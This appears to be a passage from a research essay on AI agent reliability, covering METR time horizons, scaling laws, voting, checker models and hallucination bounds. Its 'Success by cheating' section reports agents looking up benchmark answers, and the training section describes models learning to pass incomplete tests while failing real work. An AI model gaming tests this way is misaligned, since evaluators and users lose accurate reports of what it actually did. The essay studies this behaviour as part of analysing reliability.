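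In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian question what the hours in these horizons mean. They reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of the time a task takes a human. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method also predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's.

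The two statisticians do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it into minutes, the result matched METR's trend almost exactly. METR's chart thus seems to track real ability at software tasks, even where the minutes are misleading. But most consumer errands, such as comparing tariffs or rebooking a flight, probably take a person between 2 and 30 minutes, and in that range a task's length is a poor predictor of whether an agent will fail.

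### Why nobody has measured a 99% horizon

People who give an agent an errand want it to succeed far more than half the time. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short. METR (2026) estimates that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of lengths. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tasks in a row, so even a perfect score would only just rule out a 1% failure rate.

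The tasks would also have to be nearly flawless. If 2% of them were broken or unfairly scored, no agent could pass more than 98%, and METR would have to put every agent's 99% horizon at zero.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so METR expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to be growing similarly. If that's right, agents are becoming more dependable at every length of task, although the 99% horizon is much shorter than the 50% one.

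### The price of each nine

How far behind depends on the shape of the curve. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple shape in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* Suppose that a task consists of many small steps and that one serious mistake at any step ruins it. If the chance of such a mistake is the same for every minute of human working time, the agent has a constant hazard rate, and its success rate decays like a radioactive substance. With h as the 50% horizon,

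p = 0.5^(t / h)

An agent with a horizon of one hour succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

Setting p to 0.99 and solving for t gives a 99% horizon of h × log₂(1/0.99), or 0.0145 h, which is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon. A 40-hour horizon at 50% gives about 35 minutes at 99%. When failures are rare, the failure rate is almost proportional to t/h, so each additional nine of reliability requires tasks one-tenth as long. For an agent to gain a nine on tasks of the same length, its horizon must grow tenfold, which takes 3.3 doublings.

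| Success rate | Longest task, if the 50% horizon is 40 hours | Doublings needed for a 40-hour task | Time needed, at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 0 | none |
| 80% | 13 hours | 1.6 | 6 months |
| 90% | 6 hours | 2.7 | 10 months |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 6.1 | 22 months |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 9.4 | 34 months |
| 99.99% | 21 seconds | 12.8 | 46 months |
| 99.999% | 2 seconds | 16.1 | 58 months |

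The second column shows today's agents performing poorly. An agent that can complete a week's work half the time would be 99.9% reliable only on tasks of three and a half minutes. But the last column is very optimistic. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about a year at the recent pace, and about two years at the seven-month pace that Kwa and colleagues measured. If the recent pace held, agents would do a week's work with 99.999% reliability by about the end of 2031.

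### Testing the constant hazard

If GPT-5's hazard were constant, its 50% horizon of 137 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR estimated 25 minutes. GPT-5 therefore failed more often at fairly short tasks than the constant-hazard model predicts. METR doesn't extend its curve to 99% success, but doing so would give a horizon of about 30 seconds, compared with 2 minutes under a constant hazard.

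This isn't decisive, because the fitted curve has problems too. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one (METR 2026). For recent models, other reasonable curves cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to GPT-5, its 50% horizon would be 89 minutes and its 80% horizon would be 50 minutes, which is longer than a constant hazard predicts. Failures on very long tasks can also distort the fit. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded at about 60% of tasks of one to two hours but had a 50% horizon of only 59 minutes, because it failed every task between two and four hours.

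We also can't tell the two curve shapes apart by how they rank models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fits both to AI results on a well-known set of mathematical programming puzzles and finds that the rankings agree closely and the horizons are similar in size. The choice of curve matters most at high levels of reliability, where there is the least data.

Repeated runs give a sharper test. If a fatal mistake were equally likely in every minute of every task, GPT-5 would have about a 50% chance of success on each run of a task close to its 50% horizon, and all six runs would agree only about 3% of the time. But METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results only on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across all the systems. In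 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent and METR's curve gave the right odds.

Much of what looks like chance in a success rate comes from differences between tasks. An agent may lack a skill that a task needs, and then it will fail however many times it tries. The hazard could still be roughly constant within each task but much higher for some tasks than for others. In that case, the average agent's 99% horizon is shorter than Ord's formula gives. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 hours and the other half have one of 430 hours. The combined success rate is 50% at 40 hours, but the 99% horizon is 17 minutes instead of the 35 minutes that Ord's formula gives, because the more hazardous tasks cause nearly all the early failures.

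The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found is also hard to reconcile with a constant hazard rate. If the rate were constant, an agent with a half-life of 15 minutes would succeed at 91% of 2-minute tasks and 25% of 30-minute tasks. But in METR's data, 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally difficult.

METR's scores show only whether an agent succeeded in the end, so a full test would also record when it went wrong. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) does this for two open models on step-by-step puzzles, but the results depended heavily on which puzzles the researchers happened to generate. In the last six steps of 24-step puzzles, the failure rate was 1.8% for one set and 5.4% for another made under the same conditions. The paper also notes that nobody knows whether the first hour of a ten-hour task is comparable to a one-hour task, as Ord's model assumes.

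I think Ord's model is useful for estimating what each extra nine of reliability requires, but it describes poorly how agents fail. The 35-minute estimate is probably too optimistic for a mixed set of tasks, and the estimate of one year per nine assumes that the hardest tasks improve as fast as the average.

### Work without an answer key

METR's tasks are also unusually tidy, with full instructions and a clear test of success. Developers can train models more easily on such tasks because a program can check the answers. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure beyond software and found exponential growth in other fields too, but with very different time horizons.

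The November update included tasks that need judgement, and models did much worse on them. In one task, models designed tests of AI systems for METR's own use, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at test design, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Kapoor, who also co-wrote the Princeton paper, welcomed the new tasks and said the results did not surprise him.

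OpenAI published figures for its own staff's work in *Research acceleration* (2026). Its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. If agents had the 40-hour horizon from METR's tasks and failed at a constant rate per hour of task length, they would have completed about 95% of three-hour tasks. That horizon does not apply to this work, and the kind of task matters at least as much as its length.

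The author and investor Ramez Naam used such data to estimate time horizons, the length of task that an agent completes at a given success rate. At 80% success, he gets about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and 9 minutes for Google's, according to Faisal. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long. However, he had to estimate METR's horizons from a general index of AI capability. Some of the tasks that employees set may also have been impossible, an objection he discusses. If more than a fifth of requests can't be done, no agent can have an 80% horizon on them. Even so, the gap is too large to apply METR's horizons to a consumer's errands.

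### Success by cheating

An agent can also pass a test without doing the work. Some of Princeton's agents looked up GAIA's answers online, and an accuracy score counts such a run as a success. METR's staff look for cheating with software and by hand, and rescore the runs they catch, so its horizons depend partly on how well they catch cheating. A consumer who asks an agent to get a refund has no such reviewers and sees only a message that the job is done.

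### Where the evidence conflicts

Princeton's and METR's results both show that the fixed-test failure rate is falling. Accuracy on Princeton's benchmarks has risen steadily, and METR's longer time horizons mean fewer failures on tasks of any given length. Agents are therefore becoming more dependable, if "more dependable" only means failing less often at the same tasks.

Princeton University's and METR's figures on consistency are compatible, although their descriptions seem to disagree. Princeton calls consistency low, while METR's data contain many tasks that an agent always passes or always fails. If 83% of METR's sets of runs are all passes or all failures and score 1 on Princeton's formula, and the mixed sets score about 0.25 on average, the overall score is about 0.87, which equals the best outcome consistency on Princeton's tracker. The researchers describe similar figures differently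 because they have different uses in mind. A score of 0.87 is high for a scientist studying what agents can do, but low for a company that wants an agent to handle customers' refunds unsupervised.

When an agent fails a task on every run, that consistency helps users only if they can learn which tasks will fail. Princeton's findings on rewording suggest this is less likely, because a request that worked last week may fail when the user phrases it differently. Repeating an identical request can't reveal that problem.

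METR and the Princeton team disagree about what will happen to rare failures. METR expects the horizons at high levels of reliability to grow like the others. If the chance of failure is constant for each minute of a task, that growth would cut the failure rate on short tasks tenfold every year. The Princeton team argues that more capable models alone won't make agents reliable and that developers have to work on reliability directly. The evidence so far can't settle this, because METR has too few tasks to measure 99% success and the agents the Princeton team tested still fail at least a fifth of the time.

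Researchers could settle this question by testing every new generation of agents on several hundred varied errands of about five minutes each. They would run each errand repeatedly, in different wordings, and would need to score the results almost without error. If the failure rate started at 1% and METR's expectation was right, it would be about 0.1% a year later. If the rate stayed near 1% while agents mastered ever longer tasks, that would support the Princeton team.

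## What makes AI systems produce fewer errors?

Developers can lower a model's failure rate by training it with more data and computing power, or by training it against automatic checks. They can also connect it to search engines and calculators, or let it use more computation on each answer. Each method eventually stops reducing errors by much. These limits matter a great deal for a forecast of 20 to 30 years, because a method that halved errors once may not do so again.

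### More data and computing power

A language model predicts text by giving a probability to every possible next token. Loss measures how poor the predictions are. For one token, it is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 0 if p is 100% and about 2.3 if p is 10%.

Average loss falls very regularly. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that it follows a power law in model size, data and computing power ("compute"), and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general formula:

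L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

C is compute, and the exponent α determines how quickly loss falls as compute increases. L∞ is the lowest loss any model can reach. It is above zero because even a perfect model often could not predict a writer's next word with certainty.

For language models, α is small. If it is 0.1, doubling compute lowers the loss above the floor by only 7%. Halving that loss takes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times the compute, and halving it again takes a million times the original amount. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) reports that 100 times more compute lowered a typical language model's loss by only about 0.5, which is enough to raise the probability of a correct token from 20% to 33%.

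Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that general features of how current language models work fix the exponents that determine how quickly loss, a measure of prediction error, falls with scale. They put the exponent at one-third for training time and at one for both the width and the depth of the network. Halving the parts of the loss that depend on each of these three would take a network twice as wide and twice as deep, trained for eight times as long. Compute grows roughly with width squared times depth times training time, so the developer would need about 64 times as much of it.

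They see more room for improvement in the coefficients, such as A in the formula, which depend on the data and the model's design. With an exponent of 0.1, lowering A by 7% has the same effect as doubling compute. Better data and designs can therefore replace a lot of hardware, although each improvement lowers the curve without making it steeper.

### Smooth loss, sudden skills

Users notice whether an answer is right rather than how low the model's loss is, and skill at a task can jump while loss falls smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so extrapolating from the small models could not have predicted it.

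Some jumps in task success follow from arithmetic. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) assumes, as Ord did, that any mistake ruins a task, so a model that gets each step right with probability p completes t steps with probability p^t. The table shows how the success rates for a short task and a long one change as the error rate per step repeatedly halves.

| Error rate per step | Success on a 5-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
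|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 77% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 88% | 28% |
| 1.25% | 94% | 53% |
| 0.6% | 97% | 73% |

On the short task, each halving of the error rate brings a smaller gain than the one before, and progress seems to be running out. On the long task, the same model goes from almost never succeeding to succeeding most of the time. Anyone testing only short tasks would miss this improvement, which might look like a breakthrough in tests of only long tasks.

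*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that finer scoring, such as partial credit, smooths some jumps in performance but leaves others. In some experiments, researchers trained the same model several times from different random starting points, and the results split into two groups, one with the skill and one without it.

Researchers also disagree about how well anyone can predict task scores. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that scores closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases, and that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion by fitting benchmark accuracy directly to training compute, without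 using loss as a middle step. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that the best score developers can reach through further training follows an S-shaped curve in compute and is much more predictable than scores straight after initial training. A developer can probably predict its next model's score on a familiar benchmark, but predicting which new errands a consumer agent will handle is harder because there may be no earlier scores to extrapolate.

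### Training against automatic checks

Predicting text trains a model to imitate what people wrote, including their mistakes. Reinforcement learning trains it on results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the form that relies on automatic checks, known as reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The model writes answers to problems with known solutions. A program checks each answer, for example by comparing a number with the answer key or by running code against a set of tests. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the successful answers more likely. It tries to maximise

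average of verify(y, y\*) − β × KL

where verify(y, y\*) scores the model's answer y against the correct answer y\*, and KL measures how far the model has drifted from where it started. The number β sets the penalty for drifting, which helps to stop the model from losing its other skills while it chases the reward.

Training a model against automatic checks works for mathematics, code, formal logic, games and factual questions whose answers a program can look up in a database. It can fail when the checks are incomplete. If three tests are used to judge whether a program works, a model can learn to write code that passes those tests and fails on everything else, which lowers the measured failure rate but not the real one.

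The gains from adding reinforcement learning compute also level off. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) tracked a model's pass rate on 1,000 problems it had not trained on. As compute grew, the pass rate rose slowly, then steeply, then flattened towards a ceiling. Beyond that point, a developer has to change the training method or the problems to make further progress.

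Even so, the effect on overall capability seems to have been large. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them to do this largely with this kind of reinforcement learning. The best score on an index of many benchmarks compiled by the research group Epoch AI has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Reasoning models also use more computation per answer, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training from that of the extra computation.

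AI has improved fastest on tasks whose results are easy to check. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the best score on a software repair benchmark rose from about 60% of the human level to nearly 100% during 2025. On tests in tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and law, models scored between 60% and 90%. These tests differ too much to compare closely, but METR found a similar gap between tasks that a program can score and tasks that need judgement.

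AI systems can still make many errors on tasks whose answers are easy to check. A Google model won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but the best model on a test of reading clock faces was right only 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. A program can check a clock reading as easily as a sum, so models probably did better at mathematics because developers had put far more effort into it.

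Advice often has no correct answer to check against. Whether someone should pay off a mortgage early or save more for a pension depends on what they want and on interest rates over the next twenty years. Developers therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and use its scores as the reward. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) notes that a reward model can score almost any answer, but less reliably than an automatic check. For example, people may well prefer a confident, friendly answer even if it omits a deadline.

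*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared training with automatic checks and training with reward models on small open models. Training with an automatic check soon stopped improving answers to open-ended questions, whatever the training questions were. Training with a reward model did improve those answers, and it helped more when the training questions were more open-ended. Training on ordinary chat with a reward model also improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics with an automatic check. Automatic checks may therefore matter less for gains in mathematics than people often assume. However, the experiments excluded long reasoning and tasks with many steps, where an exact check should help most.

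Developers can also make some open-ended questions checkable. The multiple-choice method turns a request for an essay or advice into a choice between a better answer and a worse one, which a program can check. Developers could also train a model against lists of required items like Saturn's, which would probably make omissions rarer. But someone has to decide what belongs on the lists, write them and keep them up to date.

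### Looking facts up and calculating

A model that answers from memory relies on what its weights retained from training, so it tends to do badly on rare facts and has no information about later events. With retrieval, the system turns the user's question into a search query, chooses a few of the results and copies relevant passages from them into the prompt. The model then writes an answer based on those passages, usually with links. Tools work similarly. The model writes a request, such as a sum or a short program, and other software carries it out and returns the result as text.

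Retrieval can fail when the system searches for a page or when it reads one. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions about recent prices correctly from memory. With retrieval, the search finds the right page 90% of the time, and the model reads that page correctly 97% of the time. If every other case ends in a wrong answer, the error rate falls from 20% to about 13%. But on questions the model already answers correctly 95% of the time from memory, the same process would raise the error rate from 5% to about 13%. A good system therefore has to decide when to search and when to ignore what it finds.

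Retrieval caused several of the failures in the news tests. Chatbots repeated propaganda from the web and cited pages that didn't support their claims, and Copilot presumably found the date of the pope's death but failed to use it.

Models can make many errors even with perfect retrieval. Sinha and colleagues put everything the models needed in the prompt: a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time, but by the fifteenth turn even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. If its accuracy had been a steady 99% per turn, 86% of its runs would have had no mistakes by then.

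A few lines of ordinary code could keep that total for a million turns without an error. Using a tool for the sum removes arithmetic errors, but the model can still enter the wrong number or write a correct program for the wrong question. Users may find these errors harder to spot because the calculation itself is correct.

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so the simplest way to increase the computation behind an answer is to let the model write more before it answers. Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions a model could carry out in a single reply. DeepSeek-V3, which answered directly, failed at four additions. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of the same model, carried out more than 100, and GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100.

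Recent reasoning models also avoided a problem that increasing model size did not fix. The more false totals the researchers put into the record of earlier turns, the more new mistakes models made when they answered directly. A plausible reason is that models learn in training to continue text in the way it began, so errors in the record make further errors more likely. Without reasoning, the chance of a mistake therefore rises during a task, whereas Ord's model assumes a constant hazard.

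More reasoning helps a model work something out, but it can't supply a fact that the model never learned and can't look up. Retrying also can't help with tasks that an agent fails every time. If an agent succeeded half the time and its attempts were independent, it would succeed at least once in six tries about 98% of the time. But GPT-5 failed every run on about a third of METR's tasks of that difficulty, so six attempts would have solved at most about two-thirds of them, even with a perfect checker to pick out the good attempts. Failed attempts can also cost money on errands such as buying a train ticket.

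### Voting

Without a checker, a system can collect several answers and choose the most common one. Suppose that three answers each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and that the errors are independent. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the answers are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The vote lowers the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. With nine voters it would be below 0.1%. If this worked in practice, anyone could get almost any level of reliability by paying for more answers.

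Combining answers from several models doesn't work nearly as well as it would if their errors were independent, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

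Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes such a panel is worth. For k voters whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, and counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, while independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. People disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the models' "errors" are defensible readings. But Kohli also found about two independent votes on a task of choosing the better of two answers.

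To see how correlations of this size affect the vote among three answers, suppose a shared misconception makes all three wrong on some questions, and their other errors are independent. Each answer still has a 10% error rate overall.

| Questions that all three get wrong because of a shared misconception | Correlation between errors | Error rate of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.8% |
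| 5% | 0.47 | 5.8% |
| 8% | 0.78 | 8.1% |
| 10% | 1 | 10% |

Both middle rows are realistic. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured an average correlation of 0.46 among 15 models on a mix of fairly easy benchmarks, and 0.80 among repeated answers from a single model on a harder one. At the higher correlation, asking one chatbot the same question three times would lower a 10% error rate only to about 8%, losing most of the benefit of voting. Asking three different models would keep somewhat more than half of that benefit.

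Adding more models to a vote can't fix the questions that every model gets wrong. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. No method that chooses among their answers can score above 94.8%. Chen graded the answers automatically, so an error in the answer key would also look like a shared failure. Seventeen problems are also too few for a precise estimate. At least one of 52 models answered each multiple-choice science question correctly, perhaps by luck. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions, every model failed the same 10. People usually ask chatbots questions without listing options, so the higher rate of shared failure is probably closer to their experience.

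Voting can reduce accuracy, because two weak models can outvote a strong one. Chen tried all 455 possible groups of three from the 15 models. On the harder benchmark, the vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best model in the group. When the three models were about equally accurate, voting helped, beating three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points.

Even a unanimous answer can be wrong. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 91% of the time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found in a small sample that models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared some of their wrong answers, and that both gave those answers with high confidence. A product that shows "all models agree" as a sign of certainty would mislead its users when the models share a wrong answer.

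### A second model as checker

A system can also ask a second model to check the first one's answer. If they disagree, it can search again, involve a person or decline to answer. Errors slip through when the checker accepts them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied a simple version in which two models separately judge the same claims. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

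p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If a model and its checker each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, 1% of false claims get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, 3.7% do. Replacing the checker with one that accepts 2% of false claims lowers this to about 1.5% at the same correlation.

Many developers choose a checker from a different company, hoping it will make different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity to tell whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate checker is therefore usually a better choice than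 one that is merely different. But as models improve, it will be hard to find a checker much more accurate than the model it checks, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the errors of the best models will overlap more.

Some errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked two models to judge pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers, depending on the dataset. The rest went undetected because both models consistently accepted the false claim and rejected its opposite.

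Ordinary software can often check a consumer task better than a second model can. Before a shopping assistant pays, a program can compare the size of the item in the basket with the size the user requested, and the model's mistaken assumptions won't affect that check. But the program can't check requirements that call for judgment, such as whether a jacket is suitable for a wedding.

### Cheaper computation

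Longer reasoning, searches and checks all cost money, which is a particular problem for free products, but the cost is falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

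For someone who asks ten such questions a day, the annual cost would have fallen from about $1,100 to $1.46. If the system did ten more computations of the same size for every answer, to reason for longer or to check the result, the cost would rise to about $16. A company could hardly have offered a free product at $1,100 a year per user, but advertising might well cover $16.

The price of reaching a given level of performance falls more slowly over time. Roodman and Bye found that it falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Even at the slower rate, the $16 bill would drop to about $3.40 within a year. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market.

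The 13-fold figure is the drop in the price of a fixed score. A system that scores 75% still gets a quarter of the questions wrong, however cheap it becomes. Lower prices reduce errors only if companies move free users to better models or spend the savings on more work per answer, which they may not do. The kind of work also matters. With the correlation Kohli measured, going from nine voters to 900 would raise the number of effective votes only from 2.2 to 2.6. Searching for the current price of a jacket costs far less than 891 extra votes, and it can correct a mistake that all the models share.

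## Why do language models still guess, and is there a floor to their errors?

Language models often guess when they could say they don't know. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the lead author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

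The paper, mostly by researchers at OpenAI, attributes models' false statements to both main stages of training. A model that learns to predict text will produce some false statements even if everything in the text is true. Later training could make it say "I don't know" when unsure, but most of the tests developers use to compare models score that answer the same as a wrong one.

### Why true training text still leads to false statements

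According to the proof, a model that writes only true statements must in effect be able to tell true statements from false ones, so a model that does this badly will also write false statements.

To make this exact, imagine a quiz. Half of its statements come from the training text, all of it true, and half are false statements picked at random. Let |V| be the number of plausible true statements and |E| the number of plausible false ones. Any language model can take the quiz. It accepts a statement if its probability of writing that statement is above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues prove that

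err ≥ 2 × err_quiz − |V| / |E| − δ

where err is the share of false statements in what the model writes, err_quiz is the share of the quiz it gets wrong, and δ measures how badly calibrated it is.

Suppose the model accepts 10% of the false statements and rejects 10% of the true ones. It writes each accepted falsehood with a probability above 1/|E|, so these falsehoods make up at least 10% of its output. The rejected true statements make up 10% of the training text, so if the model is calibrated, statements below the 1/|E| threshold also make up about 10% of its output. Nearly all of that output is false, because true statements are few and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|. In total, about 20% of the model's output is false, twice its 10% error rate on the quiz.

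The corrections are usually small. Each person has 364 false birthdays for one true one, so |V|/|E| subtracts only about 0.3 percentage points. δ is the gap between the share of the training text above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it. Training keeps this gap small, because a model with a large gap could lower its loss by scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, according to OpenAI data reprinted in the paper.

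How high this floor is depends on why a model misjudges statements, and better models remove some of the reasons. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model can't tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" comes next, because "she" is too far back. It gets at least half of these sentences wrong, however much text it learns from. A model that takes in the whole sentence doesn't have this problem. DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered two or three instead of one, probably in part because it processes words as tokens rather than letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out first and counts correctly.

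### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays are harder, because no pattern connects a person to a date. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The result depends on facts the model has read because the facts seen only once indicate how many it has never seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the next bird has about a one-in-five chance of belonging to a new species. Similarly, if a fifth of the birthdays in the model's training text appear only once, about a fifth of birthday questions will be about people whose birthdays it has never read.

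The exact result holds with at least 99% probability:

err ≥ s − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question appears only once with an answer, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. For a perfectly calibrated model with s at 20%, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% with a million examples and about 19% with a billion. The paper also describes a method whose error rate would be close to s, so the bound can't be raised much when there is a lot of data.

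More training text won't necessarily lower s. It repeats some facts that used to appear only once, but it also adds new facts that appear only once, such as the birthdays in the obituaries of people nobody else wrote about.

The proofs assume that the training text is entirely true and that users' questions resemble it. The result on rare facts also assumes a single right answer with only one way to write it. Kalai and colleagues expect real conditions, which are messier, to raise error rates. They count a whole answer as an error if it contains one false statement, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one invented from start to finish.

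### Models that abstain or look things up

These bounds don't make false answers inevitable in a finished product. Several writers, including Xu and colleagues in a 2024 paper, have argued that hallucinations are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues reply that a database of questions and answers, combined with a calculator, could answer what it covers and respond "I don't know" to everything else, so it would never hallucinate. Because this system would abstain far more often than people do in ordinary text, it would be badly calibrated in the sense of δ, and the bound would therefore allow it an error rate of zero.

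This reply is correct, but few people would want such a limited chatbot. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite proofs by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. A developer can remove false statements by giving up some valid output, and the practical question is how much.

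The result on rare facts assumes that a model answers from its training, so it doesn't apply when the model looks the answer up. If a search finds a page with Kalai's birthday, it doesn't matter how often the date appeared in the training text. But searches sometimes fail, and then the model still has to guess or abstain.

### Why tests reward guessing

Suppose two models both know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. One says "I don't know" to the remaining 30. The other guesses, and gets six right and 24 wrong. If a right answer earns a point and anything else earns nothing, the model that guesses scores 76 and the one that abstains scores 70. Under this scoring, any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining on average.

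Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but may score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Developers who train and choose models to do well on such tests will tend to get models that guess.

The paper proposes penalties for wrong answers. The instructions for each question would state a confidence threshold t. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

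p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3) and the expected score is 4p − 3. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2. The penalties reverse the ranking of the two models above:

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score of the model that abstains | Score of the model that guesses |
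|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 76 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 70 | 52 |
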